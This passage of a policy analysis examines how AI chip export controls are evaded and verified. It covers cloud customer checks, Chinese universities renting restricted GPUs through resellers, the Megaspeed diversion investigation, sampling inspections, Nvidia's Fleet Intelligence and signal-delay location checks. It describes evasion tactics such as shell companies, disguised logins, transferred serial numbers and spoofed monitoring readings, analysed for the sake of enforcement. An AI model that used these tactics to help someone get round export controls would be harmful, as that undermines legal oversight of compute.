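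Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on all cloud access from China. They argued mainly that a government cannot take back an exported chip, whereas a provider can see how much a customer uses and cut off the rental at any time. They also expected a ban to reduce American companies' market share and push Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers. The argument about control is convincing as long as the provider knows who the customer is, but a provider can't cut off a blacklisted university that it knows only as a software company.

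A threshold spares small customers a lot of paperwork, but larger customers can evade it by splitting their orders. To prevent this, Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They also asked the government to clarify how far antitrust law lets competitors share information. Such sharing would expose a customer who used the same name at five providers, but one who used five shell companies would probably still go undetected unless the providers also compared owners, bank accounts and login addresses.

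Customer checks serve a different purpose under the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China. Chinese customers are normal under this rule, but the recipient of the chips must screen out particular customers, such as military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List. The applicant sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a description of the recipient's procedures. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that the recipient will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees. The recipient also may not give prohibited parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. An identity check when the account opens cannot enforce these conditions, because a tenant who has trained a model can copy the weights and give them to anyone.

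BIS also receives the users' names from an applicant who got them from the recipient, and each party relies on what it was told. When one of the recipient's customers is a reseller, the list of users is correct only if the reseller has identified its own customers and reported them truthfully.

### One purchase from buyer to cloud account

*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, an August 2024 Reuters investigation by Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, provides a way to test these schemes. The reporters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases and found at least 11 entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of the 11 named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and went through Chinese intermediaries. Reuters identified the supplier in seven of the 11 cases in a list published with the article.

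Shenzhen University, one of the four, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to servers containing Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, according to a March 2024 tender document. A company called Yunda Technology supplied the account. Neither the university nor Yunda answered Reuters' questions, and AWS said it complied with all applicable laws. Reuters reported that renting out the chips this way did not violate US rules.

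The published details end at Yunda. They do not show in whose name the account was, and the answer decides whether the checks in the 2024 proposal would have worked:

| How the account was set up | What AWS would have learned |
|---|---|
| Yunda opened it as an ordinary customer | Yunda's name, owners and bank details, all of them possibly genuine. The university might show up only in the login addresses. |
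| Yunda declared itself a reseller | That Yunda resells, and how it checks its customers. Yunda would hold the university's name in its own files. |
| Yunda opened it in the university's name | The university's name and address, and a payment from a different company that AWS would need to have explained. |

If Yunda concealed the resale, the check would fail at the first step, because AWS would verify the wrong company and find no problem. A provider that checked login addresses would still notice campus logins to a software company's account, because universities usually have internet addresses registered in their own names. Yunda could hide where the logins came from by routing the connection through its own server.

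If Yunda declared the resale, the proposal would require it to identify the university and require AWS to make sure that Yunda had a proper program. If AWS knew that Yunda had failed to correct shortcomings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. But AWS would routinely receive only a description of Yunda's program and some totals, not a list of customers. An American investigator would have to get the university's name from Yunda in China, where the law restricts handing data to foreign authorities. An outsider would therefore have difficulty confirming the result of Yunda's check.

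Even matching the reseller's name takes care, because several unrelated Chinese companies, including a large courier, spell their names "Yunda" in Latin letters. Taipei Times (2024) gives the reseller's name in Chinese characters as 成都運達科技 (Chengdu Yunda Technology).

The purchase was too small for the other schemes to have examined it. Another university on Reuters' list paid 196,000 yuan for four months on a server with eight A100s, which suggests roughly what Shenzhen University got. Eight H100s, the faster of the two chips, have about 127,000 aggregate TPP, or 1 percent of the amount that requires a license under the November 2026 rule. Egan and Heim's threshold for frontier models would also have been much too high to catch the purchase. It became public because a state university published its tender, which a private company is not obliged to do.

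A tender document also does not prove what the customer received. Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College paid 85,000 yuan for an AWS account that, according to its tender, gave access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS replied that most of the money was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. AWS's explanation is believable given the price.

The largest order on the list, for 500 servers with eight A100s each, came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the 4,000 chips would total about 20 million, well above the 2026 threshold. A company in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used, or whether the hardware was in China or abroad. The US government put the university on the Entity List in May 2024, about a month after the award, so a name check would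 have found a match only if it was repeated after the sale.

Sichuan University, by contrast, had been on the list since 2012, according to Asia Financial's *China Using Microsoft, Amazon Cloud to Beat AI Chip Sanctions*. It bought 40 million tokens (units of text) for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud through a local supplier. Any screening program would flag the university's name if the supplier passed it on.

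### Similar purchases in 2026

Reuters reviewed another 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records in November 2026. They include five contracts under which Northwestern Polytechnical University rented computing power from Chinese companies. The university does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China* reports that the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts in January 2026 for servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per contract. The stated purposes were fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good results.

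The January 2026 conditions should exclude this kind of customer, but they apply only to chips that BIS licensed for China. Reuters could not establish where the servers were or where the chips came from. The chips may well have been smuggled into China without a license, in which case nobody promised BIS to check who would use them.

The same university bought two H200s outright in October from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a supplier for which Reuters could find no contact details. Shenzhen University, which had used an AWS account in 2024, bought three H100s in September 2026, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*. Better checks by cloud providers would not have prevented either purchase.

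Bloomberg had earlier found at least seven universities with military ties seeking access to H200s, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* recounts. Bloomberg could not tell whether they succeeded, and it found no evidence that anyone had broken US rules or sought large numbers of chips. Nvidia called it "silly" to think that China's military would depend on a few dozen second-hand GPUs. The known cases are small. They show that intermediaries are easy to find, but they are poor evidence about the much larger rentals that the November 2026 rule targets, because companies that rent thousands of GPUs don't usually announce it in a public tender.

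### How often checks miss shell companies

Nobody has measured how well cloud providers identify their customers' owners, since few providers have had to do it. The closest well-known experiment comes from finance. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In 48 percent of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents.

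These firms are not banks, and the figures do not measure the share of shell companies that a bank's checks would miss. To measure that share, a researcher would need to learn the true owners of a sample of accounts from a source other than the bank's files. The experiment tested whether firms asked for documents, so it also does not show how many false documents they would have accepted.

One step of a cloud provider's check relies on a certificate of incorporation and a list of owners, documents that firms like these prepare. If many of these firms will form a company without learning who owns it, a genuine certificate is weak evidence of ownership.

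The error rate is probably a poor guide to how cloud providers would perform, because the sums involved are so different. Forming a company may cost a client a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Renting the 758 H200s that exceed the November 2026 threshold would cost about $13 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A provider has few customers of that size, so it can visit their offices, read their accounts and ask how a company with two employees pays such a bill. But it would lose that $13 million in revenue if its checks led it to turn the customer away. The finance results are a better guide for small accounts like Shenzhen University's, where a provider would rely on automated checks.

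Hardware sellers have a related problem with intermediaries. Reuters found in April 2024 that 10 Chinese entities had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips from 11 little-known retailers. The server maker Super Micro said the suppliers were "not known Super Micro customers", according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. Daniel Gerkin, an export lawyer, said the government would struggle to bring a case against a manufacturer that had done enough due diligence. Customer checks can therefore protect a seller legally even when they fail to identify the user.

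### Industry's objections

Most of the companies and trade groups that commented on the 2024 proposal, or on an earlier notice in 2021, supported its aim. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign hackers should not exploit American clouds, but it expected the measures to be ineffective. Some commenters had told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2021 that capable attackers would get around identity checks. Commerce partly answered that criticism by including beneficial owners and resellers. This makes evasion take more work, although a determined customer with a cooperative reseller would still succeed.

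Cost was another common complaint. Providers normally collected an email address and a payment method, but little else consistently. Commerce accepted that some providers would face new expenses. It proposed to let providers adapt their programs to their size and risks, to let American resellers adopt the original provider's program, and to exempt providers with good measures against abuse. That flexibility matters to groups such as i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized firms (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). It also means that two providers could both comply but know very different amounts about their customers.

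The Consumer Technology Association (2024), a trade group, argued that providers generally cannot see what models their customers train and that customers would refuse to tell them. This is a good objection to the reports on training runs, but a weaker one to identity checks for export controls, because those checks require a provider to know only who the customer is and how much hardware it rents.

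The association warned that compulsory logging of IP addresses could violate a US law that requires a court order for such monitoring, and that the proposal might conflict with European data protection law. In the proposal, Commerce had already responded to 2021 comments about European and Californian privacy law. It argued that the information is either unprotected or exempt, and its proposed text limits who may see the records. The court-order objection seems serious, and it concerns IP addresses, which would be the item on the list most likely to reveal a hidden user.

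The association also predicted that AI companies would move to foreign providers. Egan and Heim shared that worry and wanted other countries to adopt similar checks. The November 2026 rule reduces the incentive to move, at least to foreign providers that still want to buy American chips, because those providers' suppliers now ask for customer records too.

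## Megaspeed and on-site inspection of a provider under suspicion

Someone who doubts a provider's paperwork can go to the data center and count the machines. Nvidia, US agents and Malaysian officials have all visited Megaspeed International or its Malaysian affiliate. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia hardware in data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. By late November 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against it, and no one had publicly explained where all its chips were.

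### What Megaspeed bought and what Nvidia saw

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to business filings summarized in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* made the US inquiry public in October 2025. The newspaper estimated Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Two months later, Bloomberg used customs records to arrive at $4.6 billion and 136,000 GPUs, according to a summary of its article republished by Crypto News Navigator. That is about $34,000 per GPU, a believable price if it includes a share of the server.

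Nvidia's staff had checked Megaspeed's data centers and, according to the same summary, saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H200. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* quotes Bloomberg as saying that Megaspeed had imported "tens of thousands more chips" than Nvidia saw. If 20,000 GPUs were unaccounted for, and each was as fast as an H200, they would total about 317 million aggregate TPP, or 26 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

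Smuggling is only one possible explanation for a gap of this size. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. If Nvidia visited soon afterwards, many of the chips could still have been in crates. Nvidia may also have missed some sites. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many chips smugglers have brought into China, says it is uncertain what share of allegedly diverted or missing chips got there.

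The number of sites is in dispute. The data centers Nvidia described to Washington differ from those Megaspeed described publicly and privately, according to MEXC, which carried another part of the same summary. No count can be complete without a full list of sites.

Tom's Hardware reports that US officials also noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers had room for. Such large quantities make this comparison possible. At eight GPUs per server and roughly 10 kilowatts per server, 136,000 GPUs would draw about 170 megawatts. A power company's records would show whether the declared sites ever used close to that much.

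### Three allegations that need different evidence

Press reports often conflate three claims about Megaspeed: that it moved chips to China, that it rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and that Chinese owners secretly control it. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Moving the chips to China without a license would be the clearest violation, and the public evidence for it is indirect. Besides the inventory gap, it includes a 2024 investor presentation, found by Bloomberg, in which Megaspeed said it had built a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding had advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The advertisements suggest a link between the companies, but engineers in Shanghai can manage GPUs in Malaysia remotely. Direct evidence would be a chip in China with the serial number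 of one sold to Megaspeed, or shipping papers for the chips' export from Malaysia.

Trade records confirm that the route exists. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.3 percent of the value of Megaspeed's reported imports. Either most diverted GPUs do not appear in such records, or fewer were diverted than suspected.

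The evidence for remote use is better. AP (2026) states without qualification that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centers, and Bloomberg named Alibaba as a customer. For the chips in question, this counts against smuggling, because a server that Alibaba rents in Malaysia has not gone to China. Such rentals were also not clearly illegal before the November 2026 rule. Some may have needed a license under BIS's disputed 50 percent test, but counting the GPUs at a site would give only the total, not the Chinese customers' share.

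Alibaba's response shows how easily claims about smuggling chips and renting them can be confused. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that after the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba called this a mistake and said it had never diverted chips covered by US restrictions. Alibaba thus denied smuggling but left open whether it had rented chips from Megaspeed.

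The 2026 allegation that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand is also about use. Photographs or import papers could show that the servers were in Thailand, but linking them to Moonshot would require a contract, invoice, login records or allocation record.

### Who owns Megaspeed

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is in China, every shipment of advanced chips to it since November 2023 needed a license, even if all the chips are still in Malaysia. On paper, Megaspeed's owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both. When Straits Times reporters looked for one of the two in October 2025, the address of an investment company he owns led them to a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company (Cheong and Lim, 2025, *The Megaspeed Mystery*).

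Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Shilov describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Swiftdata was created in October 2023, the month BIS published the rule requiring a license for chip exports to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The timing is consistent with either a restructuring on paper to escape the rule or a genuine sale by a Chinese parent that could no longer get chips for the business.

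The filings do not reliably show who ran the company. They record that its managing director left in November 2023, but the US government describes her as its chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Megaspeed's assets grew by almost $3 billion in 2024, but its cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 used for investing activities. It probably acquired the hardware on credit or with someone else's funds, so an investigator might learn more about control from the loan and lease agreements than from the share register.

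The supply side also has a Chinese connection. According to heise online's *MSI*, the New York Times reported that many of the chips came from Aivres, a US subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. The blacklisting did not cover subsidiaries in the West, so buying from Aivres is weak evidence about who owns the buyer.

### The state of the investigations

The US Commerce and Justice departments published a joint timeline on 16 November 2026, which Global News summarizes. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore law enforcement checked the company on site. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments' statement does not identify the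 items or regulations involved, or explain why Nvidia stopped selling. Shilov's article reports Nvidia's denial that Megaspeed had any ties to China, which came four months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

The ban may not have covered Megaspeed's affiliates. Trade data from the company Sayari include a shipment of Nvidia GPU baseboards that reached Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, on 18 November 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has asked whether the "no sell" list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). An older order or another seller could also explain the shipment.

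On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. They now need a license for US goods, and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) notes that BIS will presume against granting one. The listing is a trade measure based on risk, not a finding that anyone committed a crime.

Singapore has investigated Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about where servers would go. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the police found insufficient evidence against the former chief executive, but gave her a warning because they judged she had played down her role in the company. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The Singapore Police Force (2026) has also brought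 fraud charges over servers against four people and four companies, including three from the Aperia group, but that case is separate and is not evidence about Megaspeed.

Megaspeed told NPR (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*) that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. It also said that it had cooperated with US inspections and that a US law firm would make a comprehensive inventory of its GPUs. The inventory could largely settle whether chips are missing if the law firm gives investigators the serial numbers and lets them check some of the machines. A total alone, from a firm that Megaspeed pays, would be much weaker evidence.

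### Counting chips that someone may be hiding

To account for Megaspeed's chips, an inspector would need a list of serial numbers from someone other than Megaspeed. Nvidia and the server makers could compile one from their own records. The inspector would then pick serial numbers from the list and ask Megaspeed to produce the matching machines. Checking machines in the data hall against the list can also reveal undeclared hardware, but it can't reveal what is missing.

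Checking 136,000 GPUs would mean opening about 17,000 servers. Sampling makes this unnecessary. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* of them at random from the supplier's list, the chance of picking at least one missing server is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ:

| Servers in the sample | 1 percent missing | 10 percent missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |
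| 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | practically 100% |

The total number of servers hardly affects a random sample's chance of revealing a gap, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A gap like the one Bloomberg described, tens of thousands out of 136,000, would almost certainly appear in a random sample of 30 servers. A provider hiding such a gap therefore has to interfere with the sample. It might say that a chosen server is at another site, in transit or under repair, and the inspector would have to check each excuse while it could still be verified.

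It might also fake the serial numbers. US prosecutors accuse three employees of the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme that used thousands of dummy servers. According to 3DTested's *Super Micro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, the participants used a hairdryer to move serial numbers from real machines to the dummies. Serial numbers read through software can also be faked. In December 2024, Reuters' *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up* relayed a report that some smugglers had altered the numbers in the servers' operating systems. An inspector can defeat both tricks by opening the sampled server, starting it with their own software and having the GPUs do a known calculation at full speed. This takes longer than photographing a label, which is another reason to keep the sample small.

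With a week's notice of an inspection, a provider can borrow servers or bring them from a site the inspector will not visit. BIS has not said how much notice Megaspeed had of the June 2025 check. The chief executive attended although she was not based in Singapore, so the company may well have known beforehand, but she may also have happened to be in town.

Megaspeed reportedly has hardware in several countries, and an operator with several sites could show an inspector the same servers in Johor on Monday and in Thailand on Friday. Recording the serial numbers at each site would expose this. If the inspector only counts machines, the visits have to take place on the same day.

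The operator can remove the chips after the inspector leaves, and according to Tom's Hardware, US authorities have uncovered cases in which companies did this. Seals on the servers and unannounced return visits make removal riskier, and software that reports a chip's location can cover some of the time between visits.

### Whose permission an inspector needs

Agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have no police powers in Singapore or Malaysia, so they need the company to let them in and the host government to tolerate the visit. Their leverage is that BIS can restrict a company's access to American goods. BIS warned when it blacklisted other companies that foreign parties who engage in "dilatory or evasive conduct" over its checks would face consequences.

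The check at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 was a post-shipment verification, which examines whether delivered goods are where the exporter said they would be. Singapore first learned of US interest in the company through this check, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs. The ministry says that the companies it is investigating sent their servers through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singapore market. Inspectors visiting an office in Singapore could therefore get documents and an interview, but would probably not find many GPUs. The US government has not published a count of GPUs from the check.

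Malaysia had better access to the hardware. Speedmatrix rents space in data centers there, and trade ministry officials visited those data centers. The ministry said the visits were routine monitoring and had not cleared anyone, after some people interpreted them that way.

Malaysia's paper records are also patchy. Nobody needs a permit to bring AI chips into the country. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that companies have needed one since July 2025 to send high-performance US chips out again, and that the ministry says it never gave one to Speedmatrix, so any such chips Speedmatrix exported after that date left unlawfully. But Megaspeed had done most of its buying by mid-May 2025, and chips that left in the following six weeks would have needed no Malaysian permit.

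Each government has part of the evidence. Singapore has the export declarations, Malaysia has the customs entries and the buildings, and the suppliers' sales records are mostly in the United States. Singapore's police wanted records from Super Micro, which gave them "limited cooperation". Since September 2025 the police have repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with this, and they say they have received little. In the separate fraud case, Singapore's home affairs minister described the same difficulty in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*: "We have no visibility beyond our borders". Both Singapore and Malaysia also say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Their investigators are looking for false declarations and missing permits, so they could close their cases without finding out who used the chips.

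### The Data Center Validated End-User program

In October 2024, BIS had introduced the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) program, which would have settled several of these problems in advance. A data center that passed a US government review could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each export. In return, it had to disclose its customers and admit inspectors.

The Federal Register rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required applicants to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. They also had to describe their security, their dealings with blacklisted organizations, the amount of computing each use required and, if they were cloud providers, how they managed tenants' identities and access. They had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, who would look for misuse of the computing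 power as well as diversion of the chips. BIS would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about the technology, so the question of consent would come up before any chips arrived.

After approval, the data center would report twice a year on its chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how it was using the computing power, and who its current customers were. BIS could make approval conditional on a promise not to supply "entities or countries of concern" with computing power above a set threshold. An inspector with this report could compare the chips on site with the inventory, and the customer list with the contracts. The rule did not expressly require the data center to say which customer had which chips, so the inspector would still have had to ask for the allocation records.

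BIS tightened the terms in January 2025. It split the program in two, partly because different companies may own the building, own the chips and control access to them, as the law firm Kelley Drye (2025) explains. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the conditions. Every six months, companies had to account for the chips at each facility, including any that were lost, damaged, moved or resold. They also had to report almost all ownership stakes and debts held by entities from China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and keep their records for five years.

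If a company in Megaspeed's position had joined the program, it would have had to explain a gap of tens of thousands of chips within six months and say who had financed its purchases. But it had little reason to join, because the program was for destinations where chips needed a license, and in October 2024 shipments to Malaysia generally did not. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for those shipments, but BIS never enforced it.

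BIS publishes the names of validated end users in its regulations, and no data center appears ever to have been on the list. The program's guidelines were still in force in August 2026. The November 2026 rule removed the program and introduced the license requirement for Malaysia that would have given providers there a reason to apply.

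## Nvidia's fleet tracking and its limit on Chinese customers

Validated data centers would have reported their chips to the US government twice a year. Nvidia can collect much of the same inventory data continuously from any operator that installs its monitoring software. Unlike an auditor, Nvidia can also refuse to sell an operator more chips. In autumn 2026, it reportedly used that leverage to make cloud companies accept monitoring and limit their Chinese business.

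### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service. Nvidia wrote at the time that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and is free.

An operator installs an agent, a small background program, on each server it wants to monitor. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilization and memory, along with the server's network traffic, drivers and containers (the packages in which software runs). The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts, where the operator views them on a dashboard. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine data and cannot change any settings. Tom's Hardware points out that if a monitored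 GPU turned up in China, Nvidia could see it but not switch it off.

The service also checks once a day that each GPU is genuine. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip, and an Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values. This form of remote attestation is the strongest evidence that Fleet Intelligence produces, but it works only on Blackwell and later GPUs. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so company X's 400 GPUs in Malaysia would appear in the inventory without signed proof that they are H200s.

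The evidence on location is weaker. Fleet Intelligence sorts servers into "compute zones", which represent physical sites or cloud locations. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, newly enrolled servers appear as "Unassigned" until the operator puts them in a zone, so the operator chooses the label. Nvidia's launch post describes the zones but no independent measurement of where a server is, although Wccftech described the service as tracking GPUs in real time. Nvidia can presumably also see the internet address from which an agent connects, which usually reveals the country unless the operator routes the traffic through a machine in another country.

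### What an operator can hide

The agent runs on the operator's own servers, so the operator can remove it, block its connection or never install it on some of the machines. Nvidia published the source code so that customers can check what the agent collects, but a programmer could use it to build a version that sends false readings. Nvidia describes a signature for the firmware measurements but not for the utilization or power readings. Ansari, a computer scientist who reviewed 20 proposed hardware controls, notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that chip makers designed the counters behind such readings for debugging, not to resist tampering.

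A valid signature doesn't show that the operator's zone label is true. A genuine Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen would pass the daily check even if its operator had assigned it to a zone called "Johor".

Leaving machines out is riskier for an operator, because Nvidia can compare the inventory with sales records. If a provider bought 1,000 GPUs and only 800 report, Nvidia can ask about the other 200 by serial number. That could have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's within weeks of delivery, if the server makers had told Nvidia which chips they sold to whom. The provider may reply that the 200 are still in crates, which someone would have to check in person.

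A tenant that rents a whole server normally installs its own operating system and has full administrator rights, so the agent runs only if the tenant allows it. The same is true when a provider passes whole GPUs through to a virtual machine, because the driver that supplies the readings then runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. An honest provider could therefore be unable to monitor its largest customers' GPUs unless its contracts require them to run the agent.

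### Locating a chip by signal delay

A company that wants to know where a chip is without trusting the operator's label can measure how quickly the chip answers. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so:

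maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds from a GPU that should be in Johor, just across the border. The GPU is then at most 400 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, the GPU would be at most 600 kilometers away.

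An operator can delay a GPU's response but cannot make it arrive sooner than is physically possible, so a fast response can clear a chip of suspicion. Added delay only makes the chip look farther away. If the GPU in Johor responds after 40 milliseconds, the distance limit rises to 4,000 kilometers, which puts both Johor and Shenzhen within range. The GPU might then be in China, or the connection might be congested, so a slow response doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chip.

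The calculation gives the distance to whatever holds the key. A smuggler who managed to copy the key from a chip could leave the copy on a computer in Johor and take the chip to Shenzhen. The method also needs trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, because the distance measured from a server in Tokyo could not show whether a chip was in Malaysia or southern China.

The think tank IAPS recommended this approach in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which concluded that delay is harder to fake than GPS and, though less precise, precise enough for export controls. The paper also found that chip makers could probably add the check cheaply through software alone. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have since demonstrated this approach on Nvidia H100s.

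Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, compared it with other methods. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) is an interview with one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, who says they looked for methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal delay met all four criteria. Inventory management tools, which seem to include Fleet Intelligence, were not secure enough. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. This is probably largely because sending people to data centers is expensive. Feldgoise says signal delay still has serious limitations.

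### The reported sales conditions

Nvidia does not appear to have published any rule that makes Fleet Intelligence compulsory. On 9 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reported that Southeast Asian providers now had to use the service to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, an official status for cloud companies. Eight days later, the site's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* described using the service as a condition for keeping partner status and did not limit this to Southeast Asia. Neither article gives a start date. Nvidia still presented the service as a free offer in May, so the change probably came between then and early November.

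Press reports also made the limits on Chinese customers public. Nvidia had already cut its list of authorized buyers in Asia by more than half, and had reportedly sent inspectors and called customers to check whether their businesses were genuine.

The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies worldwide to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* relayed the report on 3 November. Sales staff and regional teams passed on the condition verbally, and it applies only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said in a statement that US policy encouraged cloud providers to accept business from "everywhere they can".

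On 17 November, CNBC reported a slightly different condition, under which Nvidia would not sell chips to customers who rent more than 50 percent of their GPUs to Chinese companies. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with private communications, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, and Nvidia did not respond to CNBC. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026). CNBC's report also described Nvidia's warnings to its customers about the Remote Access Security Act.

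CNBC reported a much stricter condition on 26 November. Sellers of Nvidia's chips had told neoclouds, firms that mainly rent out GPUs, that they could not buy more chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* attributes this to two anonymous sources. The warnings came from unnamed sellers after BIS announced its rule on 16 November, so they are not evidence that Nvidia itself adopted a complete ban.

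Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told their buyers about the halt, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*.

Three of these four reports describe private messages whose text is not public. The reports are consistent with one another and Nvidia has not disputed them, so their general account is credible. But the exact wording of the messages is uncertain, and the wording greatly affects what a percentage limit allows.

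### A percentage that only the operator can calculate

Suppose a provider rents 450 B300 GPUs to Chinese companies and 550 H200s to everyone else. The Chinese customers have 45 percent of the GPUs, which is within the limit that CNBC reported. But the B300 is much faster, so they have about 74 percent of the aggregate TPP. At assumed prices of $5 an hour for a B300 and $2 for an H200, they also account for 67 percent of the revenue. The Financial Times' version of the limit refers to "services", which could mean GPUs, TPP or revenue.

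There is also no public definition of "Chinese customer" for the limit, so it is unclear whether a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company or a Malaysian reseller with clients in Hangzhou would count as one.

Fleet Intelligence can help Nvidia check only one of the two numbers in the calculation, the operator's total number of GPUs. If the operator has enrolled all its machines, Nvidia knows roughly how many GPUs the operator has and how busy they are. The operator itself counts the GPUs that Chinese companies rent, using its contracts and customer files. An operator that wants to buy more GPUs has an obvious reason to understate the Chinese share, for example by reporting 48 percent instead of 60.

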